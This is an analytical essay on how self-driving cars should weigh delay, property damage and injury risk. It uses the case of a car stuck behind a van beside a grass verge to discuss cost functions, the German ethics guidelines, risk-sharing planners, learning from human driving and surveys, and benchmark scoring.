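The verge is the cheapest option, though not by much. Waiting costs the seven people a total of $2.33 a minute, so the car should use the verge only if the van will stay more than about 13 minutes longer. The time already spent waiting matters only as evidence of how long the van will stay. A car that has queued for an hour should still wait if the van's driver is about to leave.

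In practice, the car can't predict exactly how long that is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the van leaves in 5 minutes and a 20% chance that it stays for an hour. The average wait is 16 minutes, which costs $37.33, compared with $30.05 for driving onto the grass at once. The cheapest plan is to wait 5 minutes and use the grass only if the van is still there. This costs $11.67 for the first 5 minutes, plus a 20% chance of another $30.05, or about $17.68 on average. A planner that compares only "wait" and "go" would not consider this plan.

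Changing one or two inputs can change the result:

| Situation | Wait | Cross the line | Use the grass | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $35 | $50 | $30.05 | Grass |
| The van will leave in 10 minutes | $23.33 | $50 | $30.05 | Wait |
| The grass is a lawn that costs $200 to repair | $35 | $50 | $100.05 | Wait |
| Children on the verge raise the injury chance to 1 in 10,000 | $35 | $50 | $80 | Wait |
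| The grass is that lawn, and the van will stay for an hour | $140 | $50 | $100.05 | Cross the line |

The car stays off the grass to protect both the lawn and the children, as most people would want, but only while the wait is short. In the last row, it crosses the line on a blind bend and exposes people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, partly to spare a lawn. If steady oncoming traffic ruled out crossing the line, the car would drive among the children once it expected to wait more than about 34 minutes. Few people would accept that risk to the children, however long the queue.

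A constraint can prevent both results. If the developer removes every option with more than a 1 in a million chance of injury, the car cannot choose the blind bend or the occupied verge, however long the delay. It then compares only waiting and driving on empty grass. It would still drive onto the lawn to avoid a wait of more than about 43 minutes, because the price covers repairs but not the owner's consent. Preventing this requires a second constraint, against entering private land without permission.

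None of these totals includes a price for breaking the law. If driving on the verge is illegal, the planner will ignore that unless the developer adds one. In the original case, $5 is enough to make waiting cheaper. The developer could set the price at the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, but the car would then follow the law more strictly near police stations, where that chance is higher. A constraint fits better where the law clearly forbids the manoeuvre. For a rule like the French one, which makes an exception for necessity, a price at least lets the planner take the length of the delay into account.

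### People before property

In 2016, Germany's transport ministry appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out twenty rules. When a car can no longer avoid a dangerous situation, the seventh rule requires its software to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

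The Commission had doubts about its own rule because damage to property can also hurt people, for example if a tanker spills its oil or a city loses its electricity. The Commission adopted the rule anyway because it thought a workable rule that prevents the most harm in most cases was better than one that no car could yet follow.

Applying the same priority to the van would reverse the last row of the table. If the car has to move, it should damage the lawn rather than endanger people on the bend, however expensive the lawn is. But the priority can't extend to every small risk. Even the empty verge carries a 1 in 10 million chance of injury, and a car that could never trade any risk to people for convenience could not drive at all. The Commission accepted that some risk would remain, provided that automated driving did less harm overall than human driving.

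Under the ninth rule, a car's software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident, and it must not offset victims against one another. The rule follows a 2006 decision in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others.

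A cost function that adds up injuries seems to break this rule. But the Commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, because the programmers don't know who will be hurt. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. The argument works only if the programming lowers the risk equally for every road user. The Commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and its members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can't save them all.

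The condition about equal measure is hard to meet on a verge. A policy of driving on grass saves time for people in queues and adds a little risk for people on the grass. Many people will be in both positions at some time. But a child who lives beside the bend may play there every day and hardly ever sit in the queue, so the policy puts that child at slightly more risk and saves them almost no time.

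### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build fairness into the cost function. Their planner generates many possible trajectories, estimates the risk each one creates for every road user, and sorts the trajectories into levels of validity. It then picks the one with the lowest cost from the highest level available.

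The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm to road user A in a collision with B depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes A's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ · Δv_A − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds, α is the angle of the collision, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash data, with separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the first formula gives a change in speed of about 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car, so nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian.

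Five principles then determine what the planner does with these risks.

| Principle | How the planner applies it |
|---|---|
| Minimise overall risk | Adds the average of everyone's risk, J_B |
| Treat people equally | Adds the average difference in risk between two road users, J_E |
| Protect the worst-off | Adds a cost for the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, J_M |
| Take account of responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people who helped to create the danger, J_R |
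| Limit the acceptable risk | Allows a trajectory above a fixed ceiling only if there is no alternative |

The first four principles make up the cost of risk:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

For an ordinary trajectory, the planner also penalizes discomfort and slow progress. If every trajectory exceeds the ceiling or leads to a collision, it compares them by risk alone. People can be responsible for a danger because they broke a traffic rule, drive a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision. The planner always gives some weight to everyone's risk, even that of a person who caused the whole situation.

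Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving all the principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish version, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner gave pedestrians and cyclists much lower risks than the selfish one did, and the car's own risks were similar. In the simulated crashes, these two planners did about the same total harm to people outside the car, but there were few crashes to compare. The test left out the principle of responsibility, which is partly meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that always stop, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

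Adding up several principles doesn't guarantee a result that respects any of them. Suppose one trajectory gives each of three people a risk of 2 in a million, and a second lowers one person's risk to 1 in a million without changing the others'. The second trajectory lowers the average risk from 2 to 1.67 in a million, but raises the average difference between two people from 0 to 0.67. With equal weights, and everything else the same, the total is 2 for the first trajectory and 2.33 for the second, so the planner chooses the first and puts one person at extra risk to keep everyone equal. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can't happen if equality has less than half the weight of overall risk, but the formula doesn't require that.

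Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner more generally in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises their criticism: some of the principles have lost their original context and can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights open and wanted society to agree on them, and Geisslinger later surveyed people to find values for them. Agreed weights would settle how the planner resolves a conflict between principles, but they wouldn't show that it makes sense to add the principles together.

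The planner is of little use for the empty verge because its designers left out property damage to give injuries to people clear priority. With nobody on the grass, the risk terms would be close to zero, so the car would drive onto a verge or lawn whenever this saved a little time, unless the map ruled it out.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a planner by trial and error, using the risk costs from Geisslinger and colleagues to limit what it could do. Their reward function subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and the same 15 for leaving the road. The last penalty was probably just a convenient way to keep the simulated car on course, and the separate limit on risk gives people extra protection. Still, these rewards would strongly discourage a car from ever driving onto a grass verge.

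### Who carries the risk

A total cost doesn't show who bears it. The people in the queue save the $35, but the losses fall on the council and anyone on the grass. If the same people gained and lost, they could reasonably accept the exchange. Here they are different people, and the car makes the exchange for them.

Ordinary driving shifts risk between people too. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a self-driving car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right makes the car's passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. People tend to say that cars should minimise total risk but prefer to ride in one that protects its passengers, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to program their cars to move right.

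Protecting people outside the car may add little risk for its passengers. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others produced the highest total risk, because it put the car in considerable danger. Li and Okhrin compared planners in 75 test scenarios under three risk limits. Under the strictest limit, a planner that accounted for everyone's risk was safer even for its own passengers than one that accounted only for the car's own risk. Under the loosest limit, the second planner protected its passengers slightly better.

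Tolksdorf and colleagues also argue that the same manoeuvre can carry a different risk from each person's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have detected enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that. In their simulations, the averaged setting made the car merge into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and wait for a wider one when they couldn't. They had to set the drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated drivers never reacted to the car. But the idea applies to the verge, where someone sitting on the grass doesn't expect a car and can't tell whether it has detected them. The car should therefore keep a larger distance from them than from a pedestrian at a crossing.

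Minimising the total can also penalise people for being careful. In an example from Goodall that Gerdes and Thornton discuss, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. If all cars did this, wearing a helmet would make a rider more likely to be hit. Putting a price on damage to grass could have a similar effect. A car that counted only the cost of repairs would keep off expensive turf and drive on verges the council had already neglected, making them worse.

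The value of time raises the same problem. If the software used people's wages, avoiding a wait of more than about 4 minutes for seven people who earned $60 an hour could justify driving on the verge, while for seven people who earned $20 an hour the wait would have to be more than about 13 minutes. Using one value for everybody avoids this, but the developer has to make that decision about fairness because the formula doesn't determine which value to use.

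Compensation could address part of the unfairness. The company that runs the cars could pay the council $30 each time one of them used the verge, so that the people who benefit also bear the cost. Compensation works less well for the risk of injury, because no payment fully makes up for an injury and a child can't agree in advance to accept the risk for money. For people outside the traffic, setting a low limit on the risk seems better than charging for it.

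### Do the numbers mean anything?

Goodall thought that reducing death, injury and property damage to one comparable number was problematic for many reasons. One is that some goods may have no common measure, in which case the $500,000 in the calculation isn't the value of anything. Ten thousand ruined lawns cost more to repair than many injuries cost to treat, but that doesn't show they are worse than a child losing a leg.

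The usual reply is that every decision puts relative values on the things it trades off, whether or not anyone writes them down. Governments put values on travel time and injuries when they decide which roads to improve, and a driver who uses the verge to avoid a short wait has in effect decided that the time is worth more than the grass. Writing the values down at least lets people notice when they are absurd.

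This is a good reason to calculate the price that a policy implies, but a weaker reason to base the decision on that price. If someone keeps off a neighbour's lawn because it isn't theirs, treating this as a very high price for grass gets the reason wrong, and implies that a long enough queue would change the person's mind. Prices seem most suitable where people are willing to make trade-offs, as most probably are with tyre tracks on public grass and a few minutes of delay.

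Another objection is that the result looks far more precise than the information behind it. Gerdes and Thornton doubted the value of detailed injury calculations when a car can't classify every object correctly. They thought a car should try to avoid collisions, first with pedestrians and cyclists and then with other vehicles, without estimating how badly each person would be hurt. This would sometimes lead to a worse outcome, for example when a car does great damage to property to avoid slightly injuring a pedestrian. They thought people might accept that in return for clear rules.

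The case of the van supports their doubts. If the real chance of injury from crossing the line is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, crossing costs $25 and becomes the cheapest option. Nobody could estimate the danger of a particular bend accurately enough to tell those two figures apart. But the chance of injury on the empty verge could be almost 100 times higher than assumed, and using the verge would still be cheaper than waiting. So the calculation is fairly reliable for comparing the verge with waiting, but there is almost no reason to trust its result for crossing the line at the bend.

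A developer can use this check to decide where numerical penalties are safe to use. If a plausible error in a risk estimate would send the car into danger, a constraint is better. A ceiling on risk also depends on estimates, but it can include a margin for error. It also gives people something definite to debate, since Geisslinger and colleagues present their ceiling as a question of how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) tries to answer that question by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport, much as regulators weigh the risks and benefits of a new drug.

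### The same decision in every car

When a whole fleet uses the same prices, small probabilities add up to predictable numbers of injuries. Suppose the fleet meets a lane blocked like this one a million times a year. Crossing the line every time would injure about 100 people a year, while using empty verges would injure about one person every ten years. The comparison in dollars doesn't change, because every cost is multiplied by a million. But a company that chooses to cross the line every time can expect to injure people, unlike a single driver, who can expect to cross it without incident.

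Some costs, such as damage to a grass verge, don't grow in proportion to the number of cars. If the estimate is $30 of damage per car, the expected total for fifty cars is $1,500, but the council may have to replace the whole strip for $3,000. Each pass has then cost an average of $60, which is more than the $35 of delay it avoided. The estimate can also go wrong once the grass has turned to mud. One more car then does hardly any extra damage, so a planner that counts only its own pass will assign a lower cost to using the verge than before.

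Repeated decisions also change what other people do. If self-driving cars always find a way past, delivery drivers have less reason to avoid blocking the lane, and parents near the bend may stop letting their children play outside even if no car ever hits anyone. No single pass causes these losses, so calculating the risk, delay and damage of each pass separately leaves them out.

Cars in a fleet also share errors because they run the same software. Human drivers misjudge a bend in different ways, and some are too cautious. But if the software's estimate of the danger is too low, the error affects every car until someone corrects the number.

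The company can address some of this by setting prices for the whole fleet instead of for each car. Its cars could share a record of how often they use each verge, and even before damage is visible, the price could include the cost of replacing the strip. The company could also limit the number of passes at each place. Some cars would then wait even when their own pass would be worth the price, but households beside a frequently blocked road wouldn't get most of the traffic on the grass.

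## Learning acceptable driving from what people do and say

Instead of deciding arbitrarily how much tyre tracks matter, a developer can find out how people already weigh damage against delay. Recordings of traffic show what drivers do at blocked lanes, while surveys and interviews show what people think a car should do there.

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. A network receives the sensor data from one moment and plans a path, and training corrects it if the path differs from the driver's. If the recorded drivers moved onto the verge after about four minutes, the network might learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule. But its input would have to show how long the car had been waiting. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving software, the networks receive at most 1.5 seconds of past sensor data, so their input is almost the same whether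 the car has just reached the van or has been there for an hour.

Imitation also tends to fail in situations that the recorded drivers avoided. A network that drifts half a metre from the usual path has less training data for its new position, so its next decision is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Drivers seldom stray onto a verge by mistake, so recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

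A network can also learn from the wrong clue. A driver stuck behind a van stays still nearly all the time, so the rule "if the car is stationary, keep it stationary" fits the recording almost perfectly, but a car that followed it would never start again after stopping. *NAVSIM* reports that on an older benchmark, networks given only the car's past movements, with no information about the road, matched the best results.

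Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the rewards or penalties that would explain what people did. A planner then uses these to choose paths in new situations.

### What a metre of grass costs

In the 2000s, well before robotaxis carried passengers, Nathan Ratliff, Drew Bagnell, David Silver and their colleagues worked on teaching autonomous off-road vehicles how strongly to avoid grass and other kinds of ground when choosing a route. Setting these values by hand is slow and unreliable. *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (2022) describes how Silver and his colleagues had experts mark good routes on aerial images and used these routes as training examples.

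In a simple version of the method, the cost of a route is the number of metres on each kind of ground, multiplied by a weight for that ground. The planner finds the cheapest route under its current weights, and the algorithm compares it with the expert's route. It then raises the weights of the ground that the planner used and lowers those of the ground that the expert used:

w ← w + η · (φ(planned) − φ(expert))

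Here w is the list of weights, φ is the number of metres a route covers on each kind of ground, and η controls the size of the correction. *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments* (2020) notes that this kind of inference is always indirect, because the expert demonstrates actions but never states a cost.

Suppose an expert follows a track for 100 m around a meadow, although a straight line across the grass is only 60 m. If both kinds of ground start with a weight of 1, the planner cuts across the grass. With η at 0.005, the weight of grass rises to 1.3 and that of the track falls to 0.5. The weighted length of the straight line is now 78 and that of the track is 50, so the planner chooses the track, as the expert did.

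This example shows only that the expert treats a metre of grass as at least 1.67 times as bad as a metre of track. If the same expert crosses 50 m of grass to avoid 200 m of track, the ratio is at most 4. The same reasoning applies to the van. A driver who waits two minutes rather than cross 25 m of grass is willing to wait at least 4.8 seconds for each metre avoided, while one who crosses it to save ten minutes is willing to wait at most 24 seconds per metre. The rate of ten seconds per metre used earlier lies between these limits.

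It is much less clear what such a weight measures. For a vehicle travelling across country, grass is a problem mainly because it may hide a ditch or soft ground, and permission is irrelevant. Drivers on a road may stay off a verge because it is wet, because a neighbour is watching, or because they never thought of using it. The algorithm combines all these reasons into one weight. If most of the recordings come from a rainy month, the car may keep off dry grass too, unless the engineers have included wetness as a separate feature.

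### Learning from the designer's mistakes

Engineers can also treat a reward function written by hand as evidence of what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. In one version, she gives it +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

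Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w* is what she really wants and w̃ is the reward she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ describes what the robot would encounter, on average, if it followed the written reward in that environment, and β is how good Alice is at writing rewards. Her environment contained no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero. She was therefore equally likely to write this reward whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. The robot can't tell which is true, so it picks the route that does best under the least favourable of the plausible rewards.

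In the simulations, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. Robots that used this method avoided the lava far more reliably than those that optimized the reward as written. Both kinds did worse when the software first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target. A self-driving car has a similar problem if its perception system confidently labels a flower bed as grass, because the planner then gets no signal that anything is unfamiliar.

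The method handles the private lawn sensibly. If a developer chose the penalty for grass while testing only on public verges, a much higher penalty for lawns would have led to the same behaviour in every test, so the car should treat the penalty for lawns as unknown and keep off them. The software needs a feature that distinguishes a lawn from a verge, but nobody has to write a rule about property.

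A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar options that would turn out to be good. If workers laid a temporary gravel track past the van, the car might not use it. An uncertain robot's behavior also depends on what the planner compares each option with. If the planner compares options with the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is, which here means waiting behind the van. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing each option with what the robot would have met in training, so that it preferred familiar kinds of route. They expected that robots would eventually have to ask their designers follow-up questions.

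### How a benchmark scores the verge

Many research teams test their driving models on the same benchmarks, so a benchmark's scoring rules can influence a whole field. NAVSIM gives each model a recorded scene, simulates the path it plans for the next four seconds, and calculates a score:

score = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays within the drivable area on the map. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. If the car leaves the drivable area, DAC is 0, and so is the score for the whole scene. Hitting a static object, such as a traffic cone, only halves NC. If the map's drivable area ends at the edge of the carriageway, touching empty grass therefore lowers the score more than knocking over a cone.

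A car that waits behind the van loses little or none of its score. NAVSIM measures progress against the distance that a rule-based planner could cover without colliding or leaving the road, and disregards low progress if that distance is under 5 m. Passing the van also takes nine seconds, so a four-second test can't cover the whole manoeuvre.

NAVSIM also leaves out every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, to remove faulty annotations and ensure that an acceptable solution exists. Because a driver who leaves the drivable area scores 0, this filter removes every scene in which someone drove onto a verge, even for a good reason. In the remaining scenes, the human drivers score perfectly for staying in the drivable area and 94.8% overall.

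Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a second version that is more forgiving. It adds rules about traffic lights, lane keeping and driving on the correct side, but ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. *DriveFuture* (2026), which describes a driving model tested on both versions, adds that the exception reduces false penalties caused by annotation errors. *PlanWAM* (2026), about another such model, gives the exact formula for each part m of the score:

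m = 1 if the human's score is 0, and the model's own score otherwise

Waiving the penalty when the recorded driver also scored 0 can reward a model for copying the less careful driver. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a model gets full marks for driving on the correct side if it covers less than 2 m in the oncoming lane within one second, half marks for 2 m to 6 m, and none for 6 m or more. Suppose the recorded driver passed the van in the oncoming lane at 25 km/h, covering about 7 m in a second. The driver scores 0, so a model that crosses the line there is not penalized, however far it goes. If the driver passed at 10 km/h, covering 2.8 m in a second, the driver scores one half and the penalty stands, so a model that copies this driver exactly loses half its score for the scene.

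The exception for the drivable area is equally blunt. If the driver put one wheel on the verge, a model could cross the whole lawn beside it without losing any points. But this can hardly ever happen on the 2024 test scenes, which *CodeWAM* still uses with the new scoring, because the human drivers in them never left the drivable area. So in those scenes the second version can excuse crossing the solid line, but in practice it still forbids driving on the grass.

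To test whether a model can recover from its own errors, Cao and colleagues also generated artificial camera images from positions up to 2 m to either side of the driver's path and had the model continue from there. But they discarded starting positions outside the drivable area, so the test doesn't show whether the model can steer a car back after leaving that area.

These details affect behaviour because developers also train their models on the score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) presents a model trained this way that scored 94.6% on the original version, almost the same as the human drivers. A model can score that close to the human drivers without learning when a person would use a verge, and its training will have taught it never to use one.

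### Habits that a car should not copy

Recorded drivers also do things that nobody would defend. In the Portland study that Himmelreich cited, a field experiment by Tara Goddard and two colleagues, drivers were slower to stop for Black pedestrians than for white ones. Three Black men and three white men took turns using a marked crossing without traffic lights, while observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped.

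A network that learns from camera images could reproduce this difference in treatment even if nobody labelled the pedestrians' race. Removing the images from its input would make the treatment equal, but the network would still learn from drivers' failures to stop. Suppose drivers stop at once for 80% of white pedestrians and 60% of Black pedestrians, and the recordings contain equal numbers of both. A planner that receives only a box labelled "pedestrian" would learn to stop at once for about 70% of each group.

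Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem either. In terms of penalties, the simplest explanation of the Portland drivers' behaviour is that they put a lower penalty on making a Black pedestrian wait. An algorithm that inferred this penalty would pass it on to a planner, which might apply it more consistently than any human driver. The drivers may not have known they were doing this, and many would probably have changed their behaviour if told.

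Developers can remove bad examples from the recordings, but they first need a way to recognise them. For some rules this is easy. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) describes a method that scores every driver in a large Waymo dataset on how well they kept to the speed limit and a safe distance. A developer could use such scores to leave out the worst drivers. No similar score exists for using a verge considerately, and to create one, a developer would first have to decide when using a verge is acceptable, which the recordings were supposed to show.

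Even a well-known violation can be hard to classify as acceptable or unacceptable. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs when nobody is coming, and Tesla once programmed some of its cars to do the same. Developers cannot tell from recordings of human driving whether to follow the law and remove clips of rolling stops or follow custom and keep them.

### Asking people to judge

Surveys can cover situations that drivers rarely meet, and can show people several ways of handling each one. Waymo combines human ratings with recorded driving in *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual situations. For each selected scene, raters pick three different trajectories and score them from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including legality. They include some poor trajectories so that a model can learn what to avoid as well as what to copy.

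Chang and colleagues tested their ranking of rules on a dataset from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), which contains 576 simulated drives through the 92 scenarios. Sixty-five people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and chose the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs.

For each pair, Helou and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total, so 0 means an even split and 1 means everyone agreed. Agreement was above 0.8 for 763 pairs (45%), meaning more than nine in ten people made the same choice. For 180 pairs (11%), it was 0.2 or lower, meaning the vote was 60 to 40 or closer. People split 13 to 7 on one pair that showed pedestrians at a crossing.

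Experts at the self-driving car company Motional wrote a rulebook with 14 rules before they had access to these answers. It matched the overall preference in 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. The rulebook ranks staying in the drivable area third, after avoiding collisions with people and with vehicles, and ranks driving on the correct side of the road eighth. A car that followed it would therefore cross the solid line rather than touch the verge, unless it predicted a collision. None of the rules concerns progress, so the car would stay behind the van if waiting broke no rule.

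The 78.9% is an average over all the rules, so people could agree with most of the ranking but disagree about grass. People also judged the drives against each other. Many of the drives were deliberately bad, and on average each broke four rules, so the more reasonable of two drives could still be one that no car should make. Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge comfort and speed from a simulation, and a twenty-minute wait would be even harder to judge from a short video.

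Some studies give people even less to look at. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) asked 21 people to compare trajectories in seven scenarios, using simplified overhead animations. The study checked whether a program's ranking seemed reasonable to people with the same information as the program, and the participants were not presented as representative of the public. But judgments about a verge often depend on details the animations leave out, such as whether somebody has just mown the grass or left a football on it.

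### Sharing out a small risk

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) asked a representative sample of Germans about ordinary driving, in which a crash is possible but very unlikely. Each person saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in up to 99 steps. Moving closer to either road user made a collision with that one more likely, and the total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle position. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The 29 versions of the scenario varied the number of people in the other vehicles, whether one of the road users was a cyclist, and whether participants were asked to imagine themselves in the self-driving car.

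On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, although this made a collision more likely. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a car in the middle position has a 1 in a million chance per trip of hitting a vehicle with five people and the same chance of hitting one with a single person. If the self-driving car is empty and a collision kills everyone in the other vehicle, the expected number of deaths is 6 per million trips. Moving away from the five-person vehicle might lower the chance of hitting it to 0.7 in a million and raise the chance of hitting the other to 1.5 in a million. Expected collisions would rise from 2 to 2.2 per million trips, but expected deaths would fall from 6 to 5.

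Participants shifted the car about as far whether or not they imagined themselves inside it. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, because people surveyed about unavoidable crashes tend to prefer cars that protect their own passengers. People may really be more generous when the risk is small. But participants took no risk by moving a picture of a car, and the survey can't show what they would buy or how they drive.

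The result is also hard to reconcile with the German Ethics Commission's rule against offsetting victims. A driver travelling alone would get slightly less room than a family in the next lane. This would not meet the Commission's condition of equal benefit, because someone who always drives alone would be disadvantaged every time.

### Judging the driver as well as the act

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, argue that most surveys use the wrong kind of question, because trolley cases leave out the character and intentions of the person who acts, and because preferring an outcome isn't the same as judging it morally right. They propose showing people everyday traffic situations in virtual reality and using the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, in which people judge an action by combining their views of the person, the deed and its consequences.

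In the verge scenario, the driver might be making way for an ambulance or trying to skip the queue, might stay on public grass or cross a lawn, and might leave no marks or ruin the turf. These possibilities combine into eight versions, and comparing people's reactions to them would show how much each element matters. The 2023 paper describes this design but gives no results. The researchers had done only pilot testing by then, and Autonomous Vehicle International reported that they hoped to recruit thousands of participants.

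In 2025, Michael Pflanzer, two of the same researchers and another colleague published *Morality on the road*, which tested the model on written descriptions of low-stakes traffic situations, according to NC State (2025). Participants who favoured different moral theories reached the same conclusions. Dubljević took this to mean that the findings generalise and could help train AI, although NC State reported that the team still had to test broader populations and other languages. Agreement between people who favour different moral theories is encouraging, but it doesn't show that drivers and residents would agree about a verge.

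The first part of the model is also hard to apply to a self-driving car. People may excuse a human driver for being on the grass once they see the ambulance. A robotaxi has no character to judge, and bystanders often can't tell why it left the road, so they may judge the company instead.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video of a self-driving car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. A double yellow line prohibited crossing into the opposite lane, which was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to.

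The interviewers asked what would happen next and why. They didn't ask what should happen, but some experts volunteered an opinion. At least six thought the car should overtake, for reasons such as keeping traffic moving, sparing the cyclist the stress of a car close behind, and preventing frustration that could lead to danger. Only one, the sole specialist in law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist.

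This is weaker evidence for crossing the line than it may seem, because the others were only predicting what would happen. Some expected the car to obey the line and an impatient human to take over and overtake, which can't happen in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Free answers are also hard to classify. Suryana and colleagues count one expert among those who favoured overtaking and later describe the same person as advocating strict rule-following.

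Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but limited departures may be justifiable when obedience conflicts with something more important. When strict obedience would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as it stays fully safe.

Under these guidelines, the car could probably use the empty public verge. Crossing the line near the blind bend would fail the safety condition, even though most of the experts who gave an opinion favoured crossing a line in the video. The guidelines don't mention property, so they give no reason to treat the lawn differently from the verge.

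One of the experts warned against copying unsafe local habits, such as ignoring the rules at roundabouts, but thought that a car should adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic, even beyond the posted limit, when that is safer. Following both pieces of advice requires already knowing which habits are harmful and which are useful.

### Who gets asked

What people say about driving can differ from what they do, and either can be the better guide to acceptable driving. Portland drivers would probably have given survey answers that were better than their driving, since few of them would defend the way they treated pedestrians. But a survey can make people stricter than they need to be. Someone who sees a picture of a car on a verge may object on principle, then drive across the same verge after ten minutes in a queue, having noticed that the ground is hard and nobody minds. Cecchini and colleagues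 mention earlier reports of a gap between moral judgement and behaviour, and hope that virtual reality will narrow it.

Recordings and surveys also draw on different people. Recordings include only people who drive where the recording cars go. Surveys can reach anyone, but each of these studies left out people relevant to the question of the verge.

| Study | Who answered | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|
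| Helou and colleagues | 65 online workers | Anyone with less than about 20,000 miles of driving in North America |
| Krügel and Uhl | 1,807 of the 4,104 Germans who took part | The 56% who didn't answer both control questions correctly |
| Suryana and colleagues | 18 experts, 17 of them from the Netherlands, the US and Britain | Anyone without professional expertise |

The control questions ensured that people understood the task, but a representative sample that loses more than half its members may no longer be representative. Requiring driving experience is reasonable for studying how a skilled driver would behave, but it is a poor way to find out how people feel about cars on the grass, because it excludes children and most people who never drive. None of the studies set out to include people who live beside a verge or councils that maintain one.

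Cecchini and colleagues want to involve ordinary people partly because customers may refuse to use cars whose ethics they dislike. This gives a company a good reason to listen to its customers, but not to people who won't be buying a car, such as a child at the roadside.

### From common to acceptable

The simplest argument from behaviour is that most drivers would use the verge, so a self-driving car may use it too. This assumes that whatever most drivers do is acceptable, which the Portland study shows is false. A more modest version treats common behaviour as evidence of what is acceptable. If drivers know the relevant facts, and the people affected could object but don't, a common practice is probably harmless. Drivers can usually judge whether the verge is firm, but they may not know that the council has just reseeded it, and the council can't easily object because it seldom finds out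 who left the tracks.

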